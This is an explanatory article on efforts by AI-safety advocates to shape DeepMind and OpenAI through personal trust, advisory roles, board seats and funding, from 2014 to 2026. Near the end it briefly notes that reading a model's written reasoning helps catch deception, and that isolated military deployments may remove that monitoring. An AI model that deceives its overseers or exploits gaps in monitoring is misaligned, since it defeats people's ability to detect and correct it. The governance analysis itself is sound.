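# Influencing AI lab leaders through personal relationships, and how it held up

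## The idea of shaping AI companies through trust with their leaders

From about 2014, a small number of people who feared that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a global catastrophe tried to make it safer by earning the trust of the people building it. They befriended the founders of AI companies, advised them, gave them money, sat on their boards and took jobs with them. They hoped that a leader facing a dangerous decision would already know someone who had thought hard about the danger, and would listen to them. This is *relational influence*, which rests on a leader's trust, friendship or goodwill rather than on any right to compel.

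Three companies matter most. DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, now leads Google's AI research. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later made ChatGPT. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff started in 2021, makes the Claude models. People in the field call them *labs*, meaning companies, or divisions of companies, that build the most capable AI systems. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) notes that all three have the stated goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks.

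Much of the early money and staff for AI safety came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to choose how to do the most good. The largest early funder was Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz helped start. *AI*, a University of Oxford case study on the impact of its own research, put Open Philanthropy's commitments on AI risk between 2015 and 2020 at about $115 million.

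### Why a few executives

*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) counted 45 projects that aimed at AGI, but the larger ones were all in the United States or allied countries, and people choosing where to work saw a short list. Miles Brundage's career guide, *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, first written in 2017, gave a "nearly comprehensive" list of places for serious research on long-term AI policy. Three of its eight entries were AI developers: DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain, another of Google's research groups. He advised those who wanted to put policy into practice to aim for senior roles in a government or a major AI company, since people in those roles would be more likely to set policy as the technology matured.

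Governments were doing little about advanced AI, and many of the people worried about it did not want them to start yet. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, explained in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* why the organization was making the subject a priority. He thought regulation at that point would probably be unhelpful or even counterproductive. It could slow down systems that did much good and posed few risks, or drive research underground or abroad, and loud warnings might turn AI researchers against the whole topic. A year later Carrick Flynn, who recruited for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), reported a "wide consensus" against proposing concrete policy too early. Flynn no longer endorses the piece, *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, but it is a good record of the reasoning. Nobody knew whether a national AI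 lab or strict liability for AI accidents would help, and laws are hard to reverse. So Flynn told people to seek positions of influence, above all in government but also in important tech firms, and to be ready for when the strategy became clearer.

People turned to personal influence partly because they had set aside legislation and public campaigning. It also suited a small group. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began inside FHI, had five full-time researchers in its core team at the end of 2018. A group that small can do little to influence a legislature, but it can get to know the people who run two labs, and those people were approachable. According to GovAI's report for that year, FHI's director, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had attended a DeepMind event and "Sam Altman's AGI Weekend" (Altman co-founded OpenAI). Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, was already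 talking about the need to avoid a race in which companies cut corners on safety. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes the resulting style as an "inside game", played from jobs in labs, government and think tanks, which later critics found insular.

### Dafoe's theory of impact

A *theory of impact* is an account of how an activity should lead to a better outcome. Allan Dafoe, the political scientist who founded GovAI, published an influential one in September 2020. The model in *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2020) has two stages. First, research can build up assets. Later, somebody will make decisions that matter a great deal, and those assets can help the decisions go well. Some assets can be written down, such as a technical solution or a strategic insight. Others exist only in people: a shared perception of the risks, competent advisers, and the credibility and connections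 that get an expert a hearing.

Dafoe contrasted this with what he called the product model, in which a research grant buys written answers to specific questions, much as a grant for vaccine research buys a vaccine. He estimated that most of the value of AI governance research, "perhaps ~80%", lies outside the written product, in researchers who get better at the subject, thoughtful people who gain authority, and junior staff who find training and jobs. For technical safety research he gave the written product a larger share, though still less than half. He thought good papers were still possibly the best way to build up the rest. He offered no data for the 80%, which is best read as a practitioner's hunch. If it is right, most of the value consists of competence, standing and connections, which outsiders can hardly measure, and a research group with a great deal of influence may publish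 much the same papers as a group with none.

Dafoe's historical example was the attempt in 1945 and 1946 to put nuclear weapons under international control. The most serious plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, depended on the technical brilliance of scientists such as Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, nearly derailed it, and Bernard Baruch, who presented the American proposal to the United Nations, distorted it. Dafoe concluded that a field facing a problem like this needs experts in many subjects who can adapt their knowledge to the moment and have "trusted access" to the people with power. The example gives this conclusion limited support, because Oppenheimer and his colleagues had access and used it to produce a good plan, which still failed. In an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, Dafoe largely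 blamed Stalin and the Soviet Union for the failure.

Chief executives are one entry in Dafoe's list of future decision-makers, which also includes AI researchers, activists, public intellectuals, generals, diplomats and heads of state. The essay is not a plan for courting chief executives, and its phrase "trusted access" comes from the passage on diplomacy between states. Dafoe thought that how much attention the labs deserved depended on which picture of AI turns out to be right. If a single system far beyond human ability might emerge quickly, the priority is to find the groups most likely to build it and help them have the best culture, organisation and safety expertise. If AI instead spreads through the economy as electricity did, or takes the form of many different systems, much of the danger comes from competition and shifts in power that no single executive can prevent. He did not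 know which picture would hold, so he asked for "a broad and diverse portfolio".

His own career followed the part of the portfolio that concerned labs. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in EA, that while he ran GovAI he had informally advised Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders. He then joined the company, because someone inside understands its decisions better and can reach more of the people who make them. He also gave a reason that the 2020 essay does not contain, which is that an adviser can boost powerful people who have the right character as well as inform them. He considered Hassabis and Legg extremely impressive in that respect, though he was by then their employee, which is a reason to give his praise somewhat less weight. The larger problem is that this version of the theory depends heavily on the adviser's judgement of character. Misjudging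 a chief executive does limited harm if the adviser only passes on information, but it could do a great deal if the adviser helps that executive become more powerful.

### What a relationship can and cannot enforce

Persuasion is one of several ways to influence a company. *15 levers to influence frontier AI companies*, a list on an EA discussion site, includes "convince them" alongside joining, investing, suing and regulating. The people who sought trust with lab leaders did so in several roles, which differ most in what happens when the leader refuses. A friend or an outside adviser can only try again, although the leader has at least asked for the adviser's opinion. A funder can set conditions, mainly before the money moves; afterwards its leverage is the prospect of more funding. A director has a vote, and a board can replace senior executives, but as Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023)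 observe in *How to design an AI ethics board*, many directors work part-time and rely on management for their information. A boss can overrule an employee, but Brookings' *Researchers united* argues that skilled AI researchers are so scarce that they have unusual influence over the labs that employ them.

A director's vote is a *formal right*, a power written into law, contract or bylaws. A researcher whom a lab cannot easily replace has *leverage*, the ability to deprive a leader of something they care about, such as staff, money or legal permission. Neither is strictly relational influence, because both still work on a leader who has stopped listening. In practice they overlap with it, since someone may get a board seat through a leader's goodwill. Shareholders have more options than most. *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022), summarising a paper on corporate governance,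 mentions voting on resolutions, replacing the board, selling their shares and going to court. A donor to a nonprofit holds no shares, so it mattered that Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI came with a board seat.

A lot has to go right for this to work. Suppose an outside adviser thinks a lab's next model would really help someone plan a cyberattack. The adviser wants a staged release, with a weaker version first and the full one only if no serious misuse turns up.

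The adviser has to hear about the model in time, and the company controls that. Axon, the maker of the Taser, had an AI ethics board but announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting it, and nine of the eleven members resigned. The adviser then has to be right about the danger, which takes expertise and testing that a part-timer may not manage, and has to state it plainly to someone whose goodwill the arrangement depends on. Next, the leader has to accept the argument. Schuett and colleagues point out that an ethics board usually cannot force a company's directors to do anything, so if the directors care mainly about profit or prestige, the warning may have no effect. A leader who does accept it must still persuade investors and colleagues while rivals release their own products. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Google said it would "recalibrate" the level of risk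 it was willing to take. Finally, staff have to turn the decision into a delay or restriction that actually reduces the danger, and even then a competitor may release a similar model the following month.

That makes six steps inside the company. If each succeeded four times in five, independently of the others, the release would change only about a quarter of the time (0.8 to the sixth power is 0.26). The best argument for building trust is that the steps aren't independent. A leader who trusts the adviser will probably show the model earlier and take the warning more seriously. Trust helps much less with investors, rivals or half-hearted execution. It may even make the adviser slower to speak, for fear of risking a close friendship over one release.

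AI companies do sometimes release systems cautiously. Schuett and colleagues report that an internal review committee at DeepMind played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and OpenAI released its early language model GPT-2 in stages. In both cases the caution came through the company's own procedures, which is quite different from an outsider personally persuading a leader.

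### What trust might buy and what it might cost

The most likely gain is access to decision-makers, which means being heard by them and knowing what they plan. It is also the easiest gain to overrate. In a case study, the University of Oxford claimed that FHI's engagement with DeepMind and other institutions had contributed to their emerging policies on ethical AI. Its evidence included a talk Bostrom gave at DeepMind on 22 September 2014. The talk shows that FHI had access, but a changed decision would be better evidence of influence. The case study has one possible example. In April 2020, OpenAI said it would adopt several recommendations from a report to which FHI researchers had contributed, but OpenAI had led that report itself.

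Relationships can also affect whom a lab hires for safety work and which problems they study. When Open Philanthropy gave FHI about $2 million in March 2017, one of its reasons was that FHI did technical safety work with DeepMind, a leading developer. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) listed, among the questions to follow up, how such collaborations were going. A formal right, such as a board seat or a veto, is a more durable gain because it can outlast the friendship that produced it, at least on paper. It is tested when somebody uses it against the leader's wishes. The last possible gain is the means of *exit*, or leaving an organisation, alone or with others, instead of trying to change it from within. People who have worked close to a lab's leaders may leave with the colleagues, know-how and reputation to start something else.

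This approach also has four drawbacks. A respected safety advocate who advises a lab lends it legitimacy whether or not anyone there takes the advice. Critics use the term "ethics washing" for corporate ethics principles that serve mainly as public relations, and an adviser can serve the same purpose. A second drawback, which is harder to notice, is that private conversations can keep what is said from the public. In early 2016 Karnofsky and his colleagues asked 35 AI researchers for conversations and held 25, about three-quarters of them with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private labs. The researchers spoke in confidence, so he attributed no view to anyone. Confidentiality was reasonable for candid talks, but it also meant that the public could not learn what particular senior people at the labs believed about the risks.

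Conflicts of interest are very common in the field. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) cites research finding that a large majority of AI researchers receive or have received money from big tech companies. A salary, a shareholding or a friendship at one lab is a more direct tie than a research grant. The remaining drawback is that money, talent and prestige given to a lab for the sake of safety can also help it build more capable systems sooner. Brundage saw part of this early, warning that talk of AI as a strategic advantage could make an arms race more likely. The only jobs he confidently recommended at DeepMind and OpenAI were in areas such as safety, policy and security.

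Judging these gains and drawbacks requires an account of what would have happened without the relationship, grant or board seat. Karnofsky granted that the labs might end up doing all the useful safety work unprompted, and Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that a social system sometimes offsets an effort completely, so that it changes nothing in the end. There are few labs, most of the conversations are private, and safety advocates left no similar company alone, so there is nothing to compare the labs with.

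## DeepMind's founders and the attempt to bind Google, 2014–2026

DeepMind is the earliest case, and an unusually favourable one, because its founders already believed that AI could be dangerous. Hassabis, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started the company in 2010. In a 2011 interview on the forum LessWrong, Legg said that AI was his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen close behind. After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders spent years looking for a way to limit what Google could do with their work.

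The fullest account of those years is *The Infinity Machine*, the journalist Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, published in March 2026. Mallaby spoke with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*, so what the public knows about the private negotiations comes largely from Hassabis.

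### The investors and the sale

Legg connected Hassabis to the small circle of people who expected AGI and worried about it. *Book Review*, a 2026 review of Mallaby's biography, describes how Legg brought him to the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who thought superhuman AI was coming. There Legg introduced him to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who had long warned about AI, and Yudkowsky introduced them both to Peter Thiel, the billionaire who funded the event. Hodson reports in *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 investigation for The Economist's magazine 1843, that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation to speak because he wanted one minute with Thiel. DeepMind later raised £2 million, of which Thiel contributed £1.4 million.

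Thiel did not share the circle's fears. He had told the same conference a year earlier that he worried most about the Singularity taking too long. DeepMind's ties to people concerned about AI risk therefore first brought it money from someone who wanted AI sooner. Other early investors were closer to Legg's view. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, later helped found two organisations that work on catastrophic risks. Elon Musk said in 2014 that he had invested to keep an eye on AI, which he thought could be dangerous, rather than to make a return.

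Musk had met Hassabis at the SpaceX rocket factory. According to a profile by the bank LGT, each man argued there that his own project was the most important in the world. Musk's was settling other planets. Hassabis reportedly pointed out that a dangerous AI could follow people to Mars.

By 2013 DeepMind needed more money than these investors would give it. Musk, who owned a small stake, brought the company to Google's attention by boasting about it to Larry Page, Google's co-founder. Musk then tried to buy it himself. Facebook offered more than Google did, but after talking with Mark Zuckerberg, Hassabis thought that Zuckerberg rated AI no higher than virtual reality or 3D printing. Google could supply the computing power, and Page had cared about AI for years. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $600 million.

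Hassabis had spent much of the previous year negotiating terms. According to one of Hodson's sources, the two companies signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, drafted by senior London barristers. It put DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that might exist, under the control of an Ethics Board, and it prevented Google from unilaterally taking over DeepMind's intellectual property. Another source told Hodson that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind declined to answer questions about the agreement but said ethics oversight had been a priority from its earliest days. Google also promised the founders it would not use their technology for military purposes.

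If Hodson's source described the agreement correctly, the founders had a formal right, but it applied only to AGI, and there is no agreed test for AGI. Until someone declared that AGI had arrived, Google could reorganise DeepMind, sell its products and choose its customers without involving the Ethics Board.

Suleyman set up DeepMind's health division in 2016 to build Streams, an app that warned hospital doctors when a patient was getting worse. He wrote that year that patient data would never be "linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services", and he appointed an Independent Review Panel of prominent figures from British health care and technology. In November 2018 Google announced that it was absorbing the division, giving the partner hospitals three days' notice. DeepMind said that no contract would move without the hospitals' consent, and that Google would not be free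 to use the data in its other products. One panel member, Mike Bracken, had already left in December 2017. People familiar with the episode told Hodson that Bracken had asked for the powers of a non-executive director and that Suleyman had scoffed. DeepMind said it had "no recollection" of this. The panel's chair defended the panel by saying that its members were free to speak in public. That freedom had some value, but it gave the panel no say in the merger.

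### The safety board and the founding of OpenAI

Hassabis invited Musk to join DeepMind's safety board, partly to soothe him after the failed bid. The board met at SpaceX in 2015, and the attendees included Musk and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn. That December, Musk and Sam Altman announced OpenAI, a nonprofit that would compete with DeepMind, and Hoffman and Thiel were among its first donors. Mallaby writes that Hassabis was angry and believed that Musk and Hoffman, whom he had invited in good faith, had listened to DeepMind's plans and then used them to double-cross him.

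Critics of this approach often claim that people who warned their friends about AI helped start the race they were warning about. This episode is the best evidence for that claim. Hassabis told Musk that AI could be the greatest danger of all, gave him a stake and a seat on the safety board, and ended up with a competitor that Musk's donations sustained through its first years.

The meeting probably mattered less than Hassabis thought. Musk had wanted to keep DeepMind away from Google since early 2014. He had also argued with Page at a party about whether AI might replace humanity, and Page had said it was speciesist to mind. In a May 2015 email that Musk's lawsuit later made public, Altman told Musk that if nobody could stop AI, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Musk and Altman both had motives unrelated to the safety board. At most, the board gave Musk and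 Hoffman a look at a competitor's plans.

The claim is stronger if it concerns the whole friendship rather than one meeting. Hassabis and his circle convinced Musk that AGI was coming and that it mattered enormously who controlled it, but not that Google was the right owner. That gave Musk an obvious reason to build AGI himself, and he brought money and fame to a project that Altman would have found harder to launch alone. Altman might still have started something, and Google and Facebook were already bidding for AI researchers, so a race of some kind was under way without Hassabis, Musk or Altman. But it is fair to say that Musk's alarm about AGI and distrust of Google sped up the race, and that Hassabis had supplied a good part of the alarm.

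The founders' choice of overseers also looks careless in hindsight. They picked people who were rich, well connected and interested in AI, which made them well suited to discussing AGI but also likely to found a competing lab. An academic or a retired judge would have been less risky, but would probably have had less influence on Page.

### The plan for independence

With the safety board discredited, Hassabis and Suleyman looked for a structure that would not depend on anyone's goodwill. They proposed turning DeepMind into a semi-independent company with a board of nine: three from DeepMind, three from Alphabet (the parent company Google had created in 2015) and three from outside. Alphabet would have kept funding the company, but neither side could have won a vote without at least two of the outside members.

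They also prepared a threat to leave. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race*, which draws on Mallaby's book, says that the two founders recruited Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards taking DeepMind out of Google, and that lawyers and bankers worked for three years to get Google to let them go. Hoffman had also helped to fund OpenAI, so his part in the supposed double-cross had evidently not ended the relationship.

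Hoffman's pledge of a billion dollars would have covered an independent DeepMind's losses for only a little over two years. DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017, according to the accounts that Hodson cites, even after billing other Alphabet companies £54 million for its services. Without that income it would have lost about £336 million, or roughly $430 million at the exchange rates of the time. The two-year estimate also assumes flat salaries and computing costs, and both were rising fast. Alphabet owned all the shares, so the founders could not take the company away without its consent. They could only leave and hope that the staff would follow.

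That hope was reasonable, because many employees felt closer to Hassabis than to Google. Hodson thought their loyalty gave him considerable power, since Google would rather employ those researchers through DeepMind than lose them to Facebook or Apple. Page, his superior, was also sympathetic. But Page stepped down as Alphabet's chief executive in December 2019, and Sundar Pichai, who already ran Google, took over. Pichai refused the founders' plan. The head of a listed company had an obvious reason to do so, since the plan would have given away control of an expensive asset in exchange for nothing that shareholders could see. It is impossible to know whether Page would have agreed to it, but the founders had sold their company largely because of his interest in AI, and Pichai was not bound by that interest.

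The talks ended in April 2021. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) summarises the Wall Street Journal report that revealed them. The options had included a partial spin-out and a legal structure of the kind that nonprofits use. DeepMind instead got review by an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives. The *Book Review* calls the whole attempt at oversight "a complete failure". That is hard to dispute as a judgement of the boards, but the reviewer's main evidence, that Musk founded OpenAI anyway, is about Musk rather than the boards.

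Hassabis drew a different lesson. He told Mallaby that safety "isn't about governance structures" and that a board probably would not do the right thing "when it came to the crunch". He had decided to stop trying to do without Google's trust and to put that energy into earning it, a change he called growing up. That way, he would be part of the discussion when a safety question came up, and would have a record of shared successes behind him.

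He reached this view after Pichai had turned down the alternative, which is a reason for some suspicion, but it is still a serious position. A board of nine might well have split under commercial pressure, and rules written years before a technology exists often draw the line in the wrong place. His approach also relies entirely on personal relationships, but now it was the lab's own chief executive who depended on them, and he had to stay on good terms with his employers.

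For some years Hassabis could point to results. In April 2023, after ChatGPT had caught Google unprepared, the company merged DeepMind with Google Brain and put him in charge of both. Pichai and Hassabis told staff in *Google DeepMind* that the change would help them build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly". A year later, Google also moved its Responsible AI teams into Hassabis's division, in a reorganisation Pichai announced to employees in *Building for our AI future*. Google's profits also spared Hassabis the fundraising that occupied his competitors. He said at Davos in 2026 that DeepMind felt no immediate pressure to make "knee-jerk decisions" about things like advertising. If the walk-out had succeeded, he would have been asking investors for billions within a few years, much as OpenAI was.

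### The promise about weapons

The military terms of the sale are the best test of Hassabis's approach, because they were specific and he had backed them in public. In 2018 he, his co-founders and DeepMind itself signed a pledge not to take part in or support the development of lethal autonomous weapons. Google adopted its AI Principles the same year, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract. The principles ruled out using AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

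In February 2025 Google deleted both commitments, and Hassabis co-wrote the post that announced the change. An interviewer later reminded him of the 2014 contract and asked whether he had compromised. He said no, arguing that the world had become more dangerous, that nobody could still assume democratic values would win, and that AI companies needed to work with governments. He said the principles had not changed, because the fundamental one had always been that the benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm.

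The first part of that answer is a serious argument, and many people who worry about AI accept some version of it. The second part is hard to reconcile with the text that Google removed. A list of applications that a company will not pursue is useful because nobody has to weigh the benefits each time a customer asks. Google made its 2014 promise to DeepMind's founders, so they were probably the only people who could have held Google to it. Once Hassabis agreed that circumstances had changed, nobody was left to object on the founders' behalf. An outsider cannot tell whether a decade inside Google or the events themselves changed his mind, but the effect was the same for anyone who had relied on him to hold Google to its promise.

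In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees signed a letter to Pichai opposing such work, according to Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. The reported terms state that the military should not use the models for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but they give Google no right to veto lawful decisions. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher, called the restrictions "meaningless weasel words". OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed similar deals, while Anthropic refused and lost the Pentagon's business.

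Alex Turner, who had worked on DeepMind's AI safety team for more than two years, resigned in June over the deal and published a long essay about his attempts to prevent it. The essay gives only his side. He describes private conversations only in outline and tells readers to discount what they cannot check. It is still the most detailed public record of an insider trying to use personal access at DeepMind.

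Turner assumed that Google could ignore a hundred resigning engineers but not a handful of people it could not replace. He settled on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed the 2018 weapons pledge. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to stop any deal that crossed basic red lines. At Turner's request, Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, and some Pentagon officials reportedly grew warier of Google as a result. The two had lunch in March. Turner had written a 25-page proposal for a review body under the chief scientist that would advise on military contracts. Management could overrule it, but a yearly report to the company's AI staff would list each time it did so. Dean did not take up the idea of leading it.

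On 1 April Turner sent the proposal directly to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy people evaluate it. One of them passed him on to subordinates, who liked the proposal and said he would hear back in some months. He pressed for a quicker answer and got none. News of the signed contract broke on 27 April.

Turner, a research scientist, wrote to the chief executive without an introduction, and the chief executive told somebody to look at his plan. The plan then stalled among people who had no particular reason to hurry, while another part of the company closed the deal. An executive who really wanted the proposal could have asked where it was. But in a large company a proposal can fail in many ways without anyone rejecting it, and the trust of the person at the top does little to prevent most of them.

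Turner concludes that society should stop believing that a seat at the table works. He argues that Hassabis was there for every one of these contracts, yet the terms were close to the weakest Turner could imagine. This conclusion goes a little too far, because Hassabis or Dean may have privately prevented something worse without the public ever learning of it. Turner mentions that in February 2026 Google dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, although it officially cited a lack of resources. Google's procedures could apparently stop a project that was plainly about weapons. Such a review has much less to assess when a contract allows any lawful purpose, since nobody at Google will know what the military does with the model.

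Some of Turner's former colleagues have since tried collective pressure. London staff began a union drive in May 2026, which Nolan describes as the first formal attempt to unionise a frontier AI lab. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, Britain's conciliation service.

### Hassabis's position since August 2026

On 5 August 2026 Google announced that Hassabis was stepping down as chief executive of Google DeepMind. He became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over daily operations and the development of Gemini. Nolan (2026) reported that day, in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, that Google did not appoint a new chief executive and that Kavukcuoglu is a senior vice president who works in California and reports to Pichai.

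Hassabis told staff that he wanted time and space for the big picture, in a note reproduced in 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026). He wrote that AGI felt "close at hand" and that it was critical to get the next steps right. He also planned to spend more time at Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. A Google spokesperson described the new role as expanded, denied that power was moving to California, and said that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

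But three DeepMind engineers, speaking anonymously, told Nolan they thought the lab was losing some of its independence and power was shifting to Google's headquarters. One said that reporting lines had been moving away from Hassabis for a while. Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025) reported at least one such move. In June 2025, Kavukcuoglu became Google's chief AI architect and began reporting directly to Pichai while he was still DeepMind's chief technology officer. The engineers' account fits this move better than the spokesperson's does, even if Hassabis welcomed it.

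Pichai had ordinary business reasons to want someone else running Gemini, and safety does not seem to have been the cause. Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late, Google had fallen behind OpenAI and Anthropic in coding, and several prominent researchers had left, including John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis and went to Anthropic. Staff also complained that they rarely saw Hassabis. This is a problem for the theory that a trusted founder can protect safety from inside, because he can lose his position over a missed product deadline even if nobody has decided to weaken safety.

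Hassabis still has access that few people can match. He can take an argument to Pichai whenever he likes, and he is prominent enough that his support for a slowdown in September 2026 made news. But he gave up the authority to decide when a Gemini model is ready, which team gets the computing power, and how long a test should run. Neither of Nolan's reports mentions any right of the chair to block a release. Someone who spent ten years earning Hassabis's confidence, hoping he would be the one to make such decisions, now has a relationship with an adviser to the person who makes them.

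Dean left Google on the same day. He and three colleagues were founding Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit. Alphabet is an investor and will supply computing power. Dean said that working outside a public company leaves room for decisions that are not purely in the company's financial interest. By leaving, he got much the same freedom that DeepMind's founders had wanted from Pichai.

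### What lasted

DeepMind's safety research has outlasted all of the boards. The company still has teams that work on keeping advanced AI under control, and Legg, the founder who worried earliest, is its chief AGI scientist. Its Frontier Safety Framework sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests its models for and what precautions should follow. Dafoe, once the founders' informal adviser, became DeepMind's director of frontier safety and governance. Of all the people in this story, he comes closest to fitting his own theory of impact, because he was an outside expert whose relationships brought him into the company before the most important decisions had to be made.

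It is less clear how much of this depended on relationships with outsiders. Legg would surely have wanted safety researchers at DeepMind even if he had never met Tallinn or Musk. His circle probably made it easier to recruit them, since the people who could do the work already knew that he took the problem seriously. Dafoe's post shows that DeepMind wanted such a person, but it is hard to name a public decision that would have been different without him.

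The safety teams also have limited reach. Turner points out that reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts is one of the better ways to catch deception, and that DeepMind's framework discusses this kind of monitoring. He expects the Pentagon's copies of Gemini to run on isolated military servers, where Google's staff cannot read anything and, by default, nobody with the right training will. He is inferring this because the arrangements are secret. If he is right, the contract removed, for those copies, a safeguard that his own team might have relied on.

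## Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI and its board seat, 2017–2021

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, spread evenly over three years, and Holden Karnofsky, then its executive director, joined OpenAI's board. OpenAI was still a nonprofit, with about fifty staff. This put an outside funder on the board of the lab itself, whereas DeepMind's founders had wanted outsiders on a board because they did not fully trust their owner. Open Philanthropy (2017) explained its reasons at length because the grant was so large and its structure so unusual. The explanation is probably the clearest written account from this period of a bet on influence through personal relationships.

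### The reasoning behind the grant

OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed a broader partnership in which Karnofsky would join the board and, with one other director, oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. It thought general support for OpenAI would probably do some good even without this arrangement, but wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on" the partnership, and above all on the chance to help shape OpenAI's approach to safety and governance.

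Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to any company that was explicitly trying to build transformative AI, did leading research and employed top researchers. It thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. Such companies could make safety research respectable and employ the people who did it. Open Philanthropy also thought that if transformative AI arrived within twenty years, OpenAI would fairly likely matter far more than organisations that only studied the risks. Nobody could plan well for events ten years away, so a close relationship with OpenAI seemed more useful than any particular line of research. In 2020, Dafoe made much the same argument about assets and later decisions. The forecast about OpenAI was correct, which is impressive given how small OpenAI was.

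Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and expected to argue for intensive analysis of future policy problems, a focus on high-quality basic research, and alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. OpenAI's leaders could agree to all of this without giving anything up. None of it concerned the issues people later fought over, which were how OpenAI should raise money, who should control it and when it should hold back a product. Basic research also doesn't clearly improve safety, since a lab that does more of it may reach AGI sooner.

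The grant also depended on Open Philanthropy's judgement of OpenAI's leadership, which it wrote "appears to be highly value-aligned with us". Open Philanthropy had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI as widely as possible, because some breakthroughs might need to stay secure. OpenAI had since published statements closer to Open Philanthropy's view. Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement, though it expected that some might appear.

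Emails made public through Musk's lawsuit show that OpenAI's leaders had held something like Open Philanthropy's view of openness almost from the start, rather than gradually coming round to it. In January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, its research director Ilya Sutskever told the other founders that it would make sense to become less open as AI got closer. According to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he added that sharing everything was still the right strategy for now because it helped recruitment. The leaders therefore talked about openness partly because it attracted researchers. Open Philanthropy was right about what they believed, but the leaders' public statements were poor evidence for it.

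Six months after the grant, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, told Sam Altman by email that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement, and asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation. They had worked with Altman for nearly two years, and a director who visited once a week was unlikely to read him better. The same archive also has evidence in Open Philanthropy's favour. Brockman wrote to Musk in January 2018 that it "doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and nothing suggests that he was pretending. OpenAI's leaders probably did care about the danger, but Open Philanthropy could not know how each of them would behave when that concern got in the way of money or control.

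### Karnofsky's ties to OpenAI staff

The grant page also disclosed personal relationships. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela.

There is a good case for funding people one knows well. At a public event that June, Karnofsky described himself and Cari Tuna, Open Philanthropy's president, as non-experts in the fields they funded. GiveWell (2017), the charity evaluator that Open Philanthropy grew out of, published the transcript. Karnofsky argued that ambitious, risky giving works best for people who either know a subject deeply or trust someone who does. Few people worked on alignment in 2017, and he lived with two of them. They could tell him which research was good, which is hard to learn from a grant application. Open Philanthropy's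 *Relationship Disclosure Policy* says that refusing every grant with a personal connection would mean missing some of its best opportunities.

The problem is that much of the decision depended on the same people. Open Philanthropy had identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the two leading candidates "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors", at least two of whom worked at OpenAI. Karnofsky told the June audience that Open Philanthropy would measure progress in AI safety by counting researchers and good papers, and by asking its technical advisers how good they were. OpenAI employees therefore helped assess their employer before the grant and would later help assess the field's progress. Karnofsky also said that he and Tuna gave final approval to grants. If they followed the usual procedure here, he helped approve a grant that put him on the board of his housemates' employer.

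Amodei and Christiano may have acted scrupulously, and Open Philanthropy did consult other AI labs and safety organisations. But Karnofsky's ties to OpenAI grew closer after he joined its board. His partner, Daniela Amodei, went to work there in 2018, so he was helping to oversee her employer. He has since disclosed a financial interest in both OpenAI and Anthropic through her.

Friendship is much less of a problem in an adviser than in a director, who may have to side against the staff or dismiss the chief executive. Open Philanthropy could have kept Amodei and Christiano as advisers and put someone else on the board. It would have lost some of the trust it was counting on, since Karnofsky already knew people at OpenAI, but its director would have been freer to confront the staff or the chief executive.

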